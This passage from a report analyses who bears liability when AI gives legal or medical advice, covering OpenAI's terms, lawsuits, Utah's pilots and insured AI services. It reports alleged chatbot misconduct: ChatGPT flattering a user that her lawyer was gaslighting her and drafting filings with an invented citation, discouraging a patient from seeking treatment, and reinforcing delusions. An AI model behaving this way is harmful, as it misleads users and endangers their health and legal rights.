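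### Whether reviewers stay able to review

Finding an omission takes the skill to do the work unaided, and people may lose that skill if they always work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to detect growths during colonoscopies. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

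The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they still performed without AI in the three months after. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, though the uncertainty is wide, from 16 to 105.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The patients they examined without AI may also have differed from earlier ones. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested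 that they behaved differently when the AI was off. Endoscopists elsewhere who were followed for longer have kept up their detection rates. If the Polish doctors had only become less attentive, their patients were no better off, but attention should be easier to restore than skill.

*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to grow as AI improves. In its model, professionals learn only from the cases in which the AI fails, and they forget a little with every case that bypasses them. If one failure teaches a reviewer 100 times as much as one skipped case makes them forget, people have to handle about 9% of all cases to keep their skill when the AI fails in 10% of cases, 50% when it fails in 1%, and 91% when it fails in 0.1%. A company that introduced AI to save reviewers' time would not send them that many cases.

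Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, assumes that people learn nothing from good work. That is too strong, since a junior lawyer learns a lot from reading a well-drafted lease. Reviewers would also learn from planted errors, without waiting for the AI to fail. But the model captures a real difficulty, because a reviewer who has seen no errors for three months has had little practice at spotting them.

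Another worry is who will review the AI's work in the future. People become experts by doing routine work for years, so a firm that gives this work to AI stops training the people who should later check the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also argue that today's experts are turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. On a smaller scale, Solon and McBurney's interviewees similarly report that senior partners use AI for tasks they once gave to juniors.

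There is still little evidence for a shortage of future experts. Most of the argument is theoretical, and the same interviewees expect junior and middle-level roles to remain. Bauer cites a 2025 Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no effect of generative AI on earnings or hours and ruled out effects above 2%, although AI has become much more capable since then. If AI becomes reliable enough, clients may also need fewer human reviewers.

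Catalini and colleagues recommend practice on simulated cases, which could replace some of the lost experience. A trainee could review hundreds of leases with hidden traps in a few months and learn the right answer each time. Some of the firms that Solon and McBurney describe instead give more weight to soft skills when hiring graduates. Those graduates may be good at reassuring clients, but somebody still has to teach them to find a missing clause.

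## Disclaimers, and laws that make the AI company answer

When a tenant asks ChatGPT about a lease, no lawyer signs the answer, and OpenAI accepts almost no liability for it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK agree that they rely on the output at their sole risk and will not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, and caps its liability for all other losses at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

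Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month uses ChatGPT for the contract review in the earlier example, and it misses the clause that costs $50,000. The cap limits compensation to $240, less than 0.5% of the loss, and OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing because the loss is consequential. A cap this low also removes OpenAI's financial reason to run a second check. The check would cost $50 per contract and halve the error rate to 0.5%, saving OpenAI at most $1.20 per contract in payouts.

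The terms also make claims harder to bring. Users who do not opt out within 30 days of opening an account must take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, though they can still use small claims courts. They also give up class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. This matters for credence goods because a single client rarely recognizes a mistake, while a lawyer acting for thousands of clients could compare their cases.

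Other companies protect themselves in similar ways. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) names Google and Anthropic among the developers that use disclaimers about legal advice. LegalZoom, which has prepared legal documents online for years, has customers agree at the start of its terms that it is not a law firm.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

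On October 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced a single set of usage policies for all its products. One clause barred people from using the products for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some lawyers celebrated the clause as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT.

The revised policy was not a ban, and ChatGPT went on drafting contracts for anyone who asked. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots from March 2025 that already contained the restriction. Kanchwala (2025), in *No change in our terms*, reports that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied that the terms were new and said the model's behaviour was unchanged. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, saw the revisions mainly as an attempt to limit liability by warning users. The lawyer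 Oliver Roberts told Bloomberg Government he thought OpenAI could even countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user would have broken the policy.

A more important change took effect on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now forbid "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional. A tenant who asks about their own lease no longer breaks this rule, so Roberts's countersuit would be much weaker. A start-up that uses OpenAI's model to sell lease reviews without a lawyer's involvement does break it, and could lose access to the model. OpenAI doesn't define how much involvement is "appropriate". It also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes legal or medical actions, though it can grant exceptions to some partners.

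Some AI providers therefore need a human professional because their supplier requires one, regardless of what their clients want. The human also gives clients someone other than OpenAI to sue. OpenAI's *Service terms* tell clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and not to rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient.

### Malpractice and product liability

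A client who wants to sue an AI company over bad advice has several legal routes, but none suits the case well. Malpractice is the usual claim against a careless lawyer or doctor, but the client must first show that a professional relationship existed. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that this requires some kind of contract in which the adviser agrees to give legal advice. Under OpenAI's terms, the company does not agree to do so. Clients still have some room to argue, because courts can sometimes infer a relationship from an adviser's behavior.

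Product liability does not require a professional relationship. In most US states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. This strict liability applies to software only if the software counts as a product, and courts historically applied it to tangible goods, as Anderson Kill's *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (2025) points out. The classification matters because product sellers face rules that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says some would call "highly punitive".

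The best-known test is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the company's chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left open whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) emphasizes the judge's rejection of the argument that software can never be one. The two readings are compatible. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

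The Superior Court of California in San Francisco is now managing twelve more cases together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. These cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they concern psychological harm and how the chatbot talks to users, so a court could rule for the plaintiffs without deciding who is liable for a wrong diagnosis or a missed contract clause.

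Plaintiffs can also allege ordinary negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but applies even if what harmed them isn't legally a product. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, although the court would not extend product liability to those features. Neither negligence nor product liability does much for a client who has only lost money. Product liability generally requires an injury or damaged property, and negligence generally covers purely financial losses only where there is a special relationship, such as that between lawyer and client.

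### Laws against unlicensed practice

American states forbid practising law or medicine without a licence. The early laws were written to stop human impostors. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it, and explained that the rule protected litigants from the ignorance of "pretenders".

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has asked a federal court in Illinois to apply such a law to OpenAI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's account. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he replied that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and filed more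 than 60 documents written by ChatGPT, one of which contained an invented citation. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". It also argues that a language model lacks the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with an agreement or to aid an abuse. Kalish thinks the company wants it both ways. Both statements could be true, since a tool can be useful without intending anything, but Nippon, which is suing OpenAI, says the company is responsible for its tool. The argument about intent also doesn't answer the accusation of practising law without a licence, because someone can do that while meaning well.

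The law Nippon relied on may decide the third accusation. Illinois has had a law since 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services, which would seem to fit OpenAI, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. In early October 2026 the court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit. A victory would compensate Nippon, not its opponent Dela Torre, who received the bad advice.

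Earlier publishers of legal help have usually escaped these laws. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book on estate planning, but a higher court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds. South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that LegalZoom was not practising law, because it only put its customers' own answers into forms. If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT did far more than fill in a form.

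Patients have started to make the same accusation in medicine. Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI replies that it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Another plaintiff blames unlicensed advice from ChatGPT for a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful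 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a wrongful-death suit that accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

Regulators can use these laws too. In Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state's medical board asked a court on May 1 to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. The state's law applies to "any person" without a licence, and the board does not have to show that anyone was harmed. That makes the case easier to prove than a patient's claim, but the order the board wants would not compensate any patient.

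### Consumer protection suits

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under laws against deceiving consumers, which require neither a product nor a professional relationship. The eight coordinated their suits and share lawyers but filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of the coverage concerned children, but Iowa's suit also makes accusations about dangerous medical advice (Japan Today, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*). Texas sued on October 23, also naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

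These suits could cost the company far more than any one client's claim. In August, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state, along with a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, for $18 billion. The attorneys general also never agreed to OpenAI's damage cap or arbitration clause. But their suits are a poor remedy when an AI misses a clause in one lease, because states sue over patterns of conduct they have noticed.

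### Utah's draft

Utah's draft law of November 24, 2026 would avoid most of these difficulties in medicine by deciding in advance who counts as the provider. It has no bill number yet, and the office that posted it calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic distinguishes three classes of clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the system does | Liability if it is wrong |
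|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and acts only after a clinician's decision | Clinician presumed careful unless the error was reasonably detectable; no such protection for the hospital or developer |
| Directive | Acts before a clinician's review, under an approved written protocol | Whoever controls the system, as a health care provider |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Whoever controls the system, as a health care provider |

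For the last two classes, the draft removes the main obstacle to a malpractice claim, the requirement that the company must have agreed to be the patient's doctor. The controllers include the developer and anyone else with the right or practical ability to run, set up, limit or switch off the system.

The patient could recover the full sum from any one controller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous system causes $1 million of harm, and a court blames a start-up for 70% of it and a hospital that configured the system for 30%. The start-up has only $100,000 left. If each controller paid only its own share, the patient would receive $400,000. Under the draft, the hospital would pay the patient $1 million and bear whatever it could not recover from the start-up. The patient would not need to work out which company made the mistake or whether it could pay, the difficulty Spindler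 raised about robots with several suppliers.

A rule this broad could also make a careful hospital pay for harm caused by a careless start-up, so hospitals may refuse to work with small companies. Model developers have a similar worry. OpenAI can disable a start-up's access to its model, which might make it a controller of every autonomous clinic built on that model. The simplest way for OpenAI to protect itself would be to forbid such clinics, and its usage policies already come close to that.

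Companies in Utah's sandbox (the state's programme for testing AI under temporary agreements) could still get reduced fines or time to fix a violation. But no agreement could waive malpractice liability, so patients would keep their right to compensation.

Patients of assistive systems have the weakest protection. A clinician who follows a wrong suggestion is not liable if nothing could reasonably have revealed the error, and the company counts as a health care provider only for the other two classes of system. The patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the system, or bring an ordinary product claim against the developer. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to keep a clinician in the process, even one who adds little competence.

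### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts are still arguing over. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Companies cannot contract out of this liability, so a cap like OpenAI's would not limit these claims.

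The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. A patient injured by a diagnostic system may therefore have a strong case, but a tenant or small firm that loses $50,000 over a lease must rely on national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

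Even when bad advice causes physical harm, the software that gave it may not count as defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the paper. The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either. An AI company could argue that its chatbot worked as designed and only the information was wrong. A claimant could answer that a chatbot, unlike newsprint, is made to produce information. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but no court has tested it under the new rules.

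### American bills and new state laws

The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would likewise treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. According to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), Congress had passed no significant legislation on AI in health care by May 2026. A more recent discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs clinical functions on its own.

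Several of the state laws that Silverboard and colleagues review control whether an AI system can pass for a licensed professional. Tennessee forbids developers to advertise an AI system as able to act as a licensed mental health professional. Similar rules for chatbots in Idaho and Nebraska take effect in July 2027. Delaware bars any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse. A company can obey all of these laws and still give bad advice without being held liable. Oregon goes further by letting harmed users sue chatbot operators from January 2027, but the duties in its law concern disclosure, suicide prevention and the protection of minors.

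A New York Senate bill from 2025, as introduced, would let users sue the owner of a chatbot for advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

### Whether liability would end cheap advice

The main objection to such laws is that companies would stop giving the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free chatbot's answers about rent increases save the average user $30, but one answer in a thousand costs its user $2,000. Users gain $28 on average. If the company has to pay for the mistakes, it loses an average of $2 per answer and receives none of the $30, so it would save money by refusing the question. People who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of court filings by people who represent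 themselves.

The objection is weaker for services that charge. In the contract example, a provider that had to cover the full loss would raise its price from $20 to $520, or to $320 once it found the $50 check worth making. The client was already bearing an expected loss of $500, so the client's total expected cost would fall from $520 to $320. But a client who could pay $20 and not $320 would still lose access, and these figures leave out the cost of lawsuits.

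The effect of AI advice also depends on what people would do without it. Someone with a $300 dispute and no lawyer may have no alternative to a chatbot. Winters, by his own account, would have sought treatment if ChatGPT had not discouraged him, and in cases like his the chatbot's advice replaces better advice. In medicine, recognizing AI as a provider could even widen access. The Cicero Institute argues that without a licence, AI companies cannot get insurers to pay them and must either charge patients directly or sell to existing providers.

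Lawmakers can preserve most of the free advice by choosing where liability begins. Utah's draft would impose provider status only on systems that act before a clinician's review, so it would not cover questions put to a general chatbot. The New York bill would cover those questions, so the objection applies much more strongly to it. Companies would also pay less if they were liable only for careless mistakes, but clients would then have to prove carelessness in a system they cannot inspect.

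## AI providers that accept liability by contract or insurance

Some AI companies have accepted liability that no law imposed on them. OpenAI's terms show how easily a company can avoid paying for mistakes, but a provider that knows its work is good can profit from promising to pay when it is wrong.

### Why a good provider would volunteer

In a 1981 paper on warranties, the economist Sanford Grossman argued that buyers can learn something about a product's quality from whether its seller is willing to promise to pay for failures, because that promise costs the seller more if the product fails often.

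Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI services each spend $20 to review a contract. One misses the bad clause in 1% of contracts and the other in 5%, and a missed clause costs the client $50,000. Clients cannot tell the services apart. If both charge $20 and pay clients nothing for errors, a client who picks one at random has an expected cost of $1,520, including the fee. The better service then promises to pay $30,000 for every missed clause and raises its price to $600.

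| Per review | Misses 1% | Misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $20 | $20 |
| Expected payouts | $300 | $1,500 |
| Profit at a price of $600 | $280 | –$920 |

The client now pays $600 and expects to bear $200 of uncovered loss, so its expected total cost falls from $1,520 to $800. The worse service would lose an average of $920 per review if it copied the offer, because it would have to charge at least $1,520 to break even. The client doesn't need to know either service's error rate, as long as it knows that a careless service could not afford to make this promise at this price.

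Grossman also argues that once good sellers offer warranties, buyers become suspicious of sellers who don't. Without a guarantee, a third service that misses 3% of clauses would look like the worst one, so its provider offers a guarantee too, at a price above $920. By this logic, every provider except the worst ends up offering one.

Most AI companies instead disclaim liability. Grossman's model has buyers who can show afterwards that the product failed, which buyers of credence goods often can't do. If only one in ten clients with a missed clause collects, the promise costs the better service $30 per review and the worse one $150. At a price of $600, the worse service can make the same promise and still earn $430 per review, so clients can't use the promise to identify the better service. Voluntary promises should therefore be most common where mistakes come to light and the possible loss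 is small.

### Liability-as-a-service

Catalini and colleagues argue that such promises will become a main line of business. Because people can't check cheap AI work as fast as it is produced, plausible work becomes abundant, and clients pay for someone willing to accept liability for it, which they call "liability-as-a-service". Companies would charge for results instead of access to software, and investors would value them for their ability to absorb rare large losses and price the risk sensibly. In the contract example, the review costs $20, and most of the $600 price pays for the guarantee.

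To set that price, a provider must know its own error rate. If checking is as scarce as Catalini and colleagues expect, few providers will have enough checked cases to know theirs, and those that do will have a large advantage. Catalini and colleagues also warn that companies may profit from selling unchecked work and leaving others to bear the harm. A company has little reason to sell insured results if it can sell uninsured ones at nearly the same price, so the prediction depends on clients or courts preventing this.

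So far, providers have promised much less than the word "insured" might suggest.

| Service | Who pays | Up to what sum | For what | Who controls the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax software | The software company | Penalties and interest, up to $10,000 at H&R Block | Calculation errors | The software company |
| Digital Diagnostics (eye disease) | The company and its insurer | Not published | Wrong diagnoses, if the clinic uses the system as approved | The company |
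| Doctronic (prescription renewals) | The company and its insurer | Not published | Malpractice | The company, under an agreement with Utah |
| Nolla Health (acne prescriptions) | The company, from insurance or its own funds | Not published | Physical, medical or legal harm | The company, under an agreement with Utah |
| Garfield (debt recovery) | The law firm and its insurer | At least £3 million of cover per claim | Breach of a solicitor's duties | The firm, but not the underlying model |
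| Chinese AI-lawyer policy | The insurer | 50,000 yuan per claim | Mistakes by the AI lawyer | The AI lawyer's operator |

### The older example of tax software

American tax software has come with accuracy guarantees for years. If a calculation error in TurboTax or H&R Block's software leads the tax authority to charge a customer penalties and interest, the company pays them. For example, if an error causes a customer to underpay by $5,000 and the authority adds $1,000 in penalties and $400 in interest, the company pays the $1,400 and the customer pays only the $5,000 they already owed.

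The guarantee does not cover wrong figures that the customer typed in, which protects the company from paying for customers' carelessness and gives them a reason to be careful. An AI contract reviewer would need a similar exception for clients who forget to upload a page. There would probably be more disputes over it, because it is harder to say what a client should have mentioned about a lease than what belongs in a box on a tax form.

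A customer can also lose money by overpaying, for example because the software never asked about a deduction. The tax authority has no reason to look for this mistake, and most customers never find it. TurboTax promises only to refund the price of the software if another method produces a larger tax refund. The companies cover errors that an outsider is likely to discover, but offer much less for errors like overpayment, which resemble undertreatment.

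### Digital Diagnostics

Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, sells a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's retinas, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician interprets the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the system in 2018, after a trial in which it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

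Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the diagnoses its AI makes from eye photographs. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, and two co-authors argued in 2020 that companies that create autonomous AI should be liable for harm from its diagnoses when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. The American Medical Association had taken a similar position in 2019. A clinic that takes the photographs badly, or tests patients outside the approved group, cannot expect the company to pay.

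This promise matters most to the clinic that buys the system. A family doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result, and would be unwise to accept liability for it. By accepting the liability itself, Digital Diagnostics removes the clinic's main reason not to buy the system.

Accepting malpractice liability is a weaker promise than guaranteeing a result. The system missed 13% of the patients with disease in its trial. To receive compensation, a patient whose disease it missed would normally have to show that the company fell short of the accepted standard of care, and a company that had its system tested and published its error rate has a good defence. Repeating each patient's test every year gives the system another chance to catch the disease, which also makes the risk easier to insure.

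### Doctronic's promise and its small print

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah for $4. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and allergies, checks their prescription history, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that the company has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. Doctronic says the policy holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor.

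Doctronic's terms of service promised patients much less. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the state's pilots, noted in a memorandum of May 6 that the terms declared that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so if a court had upheld these terms, the malpractice policy would have been worth almost nothing to an injured patient. American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of medical negligence, but the patient would have had to win that argument first.

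The office proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board list updated terms among the pilot's improvements. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in its programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must insure or self-insure against the risks of AI decisions before treating anyone. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires applicants to give the state their insurance policy and customer agreement before signing.

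None of these documents sets a minimum sum, whereas the Cicero Institute's model bill suggests $1 million per claim. The contract Doctronic and the state signed in October 2025, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has no insurance clause and requires only that the company have the financial resources to operate responsibly. Self-insurance means that the company pays claims from its own funds, so a patient's protection depends on how much money a start-up has left.

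A $4 fee leaves little for payouts. If a serious injury costs $1 million, one in every 250,000 renewals uses up all the fee revenue. Errors that serious may well be rarer because of which drugs the service covers, but nobody can show this yet. Until then, the company's investors or income from its other services, such as its $39 video visits, must help cover the risk.

### The doctor whose name is on the renewal

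Every AI renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor whom the company employs or contracts. The office cites this as proof that each order has an accountable practitioner, and says that licensing standards for these professionals are unaffected. The signed contract does not quite support this, because the state agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and does not deal directly with the patient.

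This protects the doctor from taking the blame for the AI's mistakes, which seems fair because the doctor may never see the case. It also means the doctor's licence is no longer at stake for prescriptions issued in their name. The contract waives none of the patients' legal remedies, so they can still sue, but in practice their protection depends mostly on malpractice law and the company's ability to pay.

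Doctors will review fewer renewals as the pilot advances. Under the original contract, a doctor would approve the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, check those of the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The state has since tightened the first step, so a doctor must review 250 renewals for each group of drugs.

Doctronic tells the public that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to its application to the state, that figure is for treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those cases, though reviewers preferred the AI in about a third of the mismatches. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood pressure medicine, so the study is weak evidence of how often the insured service will go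 wrong.

### What the medical bodies objected to

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

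The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI's questions covered the points the board had raised, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval answered the board's worry for the moment, but the pilot is meant to test whether that approval is needed. The board gained more from its complaint about consultation, and now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

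The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, raised this concern about the later phases in June. It argued that high agreement between the AI and doctors does not establish that the system is safe on its own, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. According to the state's slides, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months after launch, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

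But a doctor approved all of those renewals, so the lack of incidents reflects the doctor and the AI together. The AI's recommendations before the doctor's review are better evidence of how safe the AI is on its own, but ruling out rare disasters takes many cases. Even 1,000 renewals without a dangerous recommendation would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

Critics also objected that Doctronic works without a patient's full medical record. The office replied that telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without one, and that a Utah pharmacist can supply 30 days of many medicines in an emergency using the pharmacy's own records. It conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because a full record matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring a full record would shut out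 many people the pilot is meant to help. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

The critics won more concessions on individual drugs. The state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the office proposed extra questions, laboratory tests and doctor's visits for blood thinners. These precautions make the service safer, but also slower and more expensive than a $4 renewal that takes half an hour.

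The College of Physicians said it was unresolved who would be accountable when a patient was harmed. The state's answer is that patients can sue as before, the company must insure or self-insure, and a doctor's name is on every order. That settles who is supposed to pay, but not how much money will be available or whether a court would treat the AI's decision as the company's malpractice or the doctor's. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected more broadly, telling Nolan that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" and that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Insurance can compensate patients harmed by those errors, but it doesn't provide anyone to notice when a case isn't routine.

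### Nolla Health

Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions. Adults answer questions and send photographs of their faces, and the system chooses among approved treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Utah appears to have learned from Doctronic's terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla's user terms from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's output. Nolla had to submit the terms for review before it launched. This is the clearest published promise in any of the medical arrangements, but it covers only the terms and does not guarantee that Nolla can pay.

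The risk is also unusually small because the system can prescribe only creams, gels and similar treatments, and it excludes minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A wrong prescription will usually mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks.

Accounts of the safeguards differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients in which a doctor approves each prescription, a second stage of 500 patients with daily checks afterwards, and then weekly checks of a sample. The office describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors approve each prescription. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI, and the system must not have missed any case it should have stopped. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is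 only slightly above the threshold.

Utah's permission does not settle whether the service is legal under federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. Digital Diagnostics resolved the first question for its own system by getting FDA authorization before selling it in the United States.

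### Garfield and the Chinese AI-lawyer policy

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its services range from a polite £2 reminder to the documents for a small claims trial. It was the first firm of its kind that the authority had approved.

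Garfield's clients get nearly all the protections that clients of an ordinary law firm get. Named solicitors are accountable to the regulator for whatever the system produces. The firm must buy insurance on the regulator's standard terms, which require a company to have at least £3 million of cover per claim. That is 300 times the largest debt Garfield handles. Individuals and very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation of up to £50,000 without a lawsuit.

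Garfield also limits the risk of errors. Its system does not propose case law, so it has little opportunity to invent cases, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he was checking all the system's output and would later check only samples, much as in Utah.

Garfield weakens the claim that a human must do or read the work before a client can hold someone to account. It doesn't show that clients would accept a service with no liable human, because its solicitors remain answerable for documents they may not have read. It also doesn't show that the arrangement would work for a £5 million lease, where the standard cover might be too small and errors much harder to find.

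An insurance policy for AI lawyers, introduced in China in August 2026, pays up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) per claim. That may be enough for a dispute over a rental deposit or a month's unpaid wages, but a client who lost $50,000 over a lease would recover at most about 14% of it. The low limit also makes the policy a weaker signal of quality. In the earlier example, a promise to pay $7,000 per missed clause would cost the better service $70 per review and the worse one $350. The worse service could afford to copy that promise at any price above $370, compared with $1,520 for the full $30,000 promise.

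### Three ways to organize the promise

An integrated provider builds the system, runs it and accepts liability for the result, as Digital Diagnostics does. The client or clinic has one company to pursue, and the company that pays for errors can also correct them in the model. But this approach is slow and expensive, and it seems to suit narrow tasks best. A company can estimate how often its system will miss one eye disease, but OpenAI would find it much harder to estimate the cost of errors across every legal and medical question that ChatGPT might receive. This helps explain why OpenAI is among the providers that promise the least, even though its systems are the most capable.

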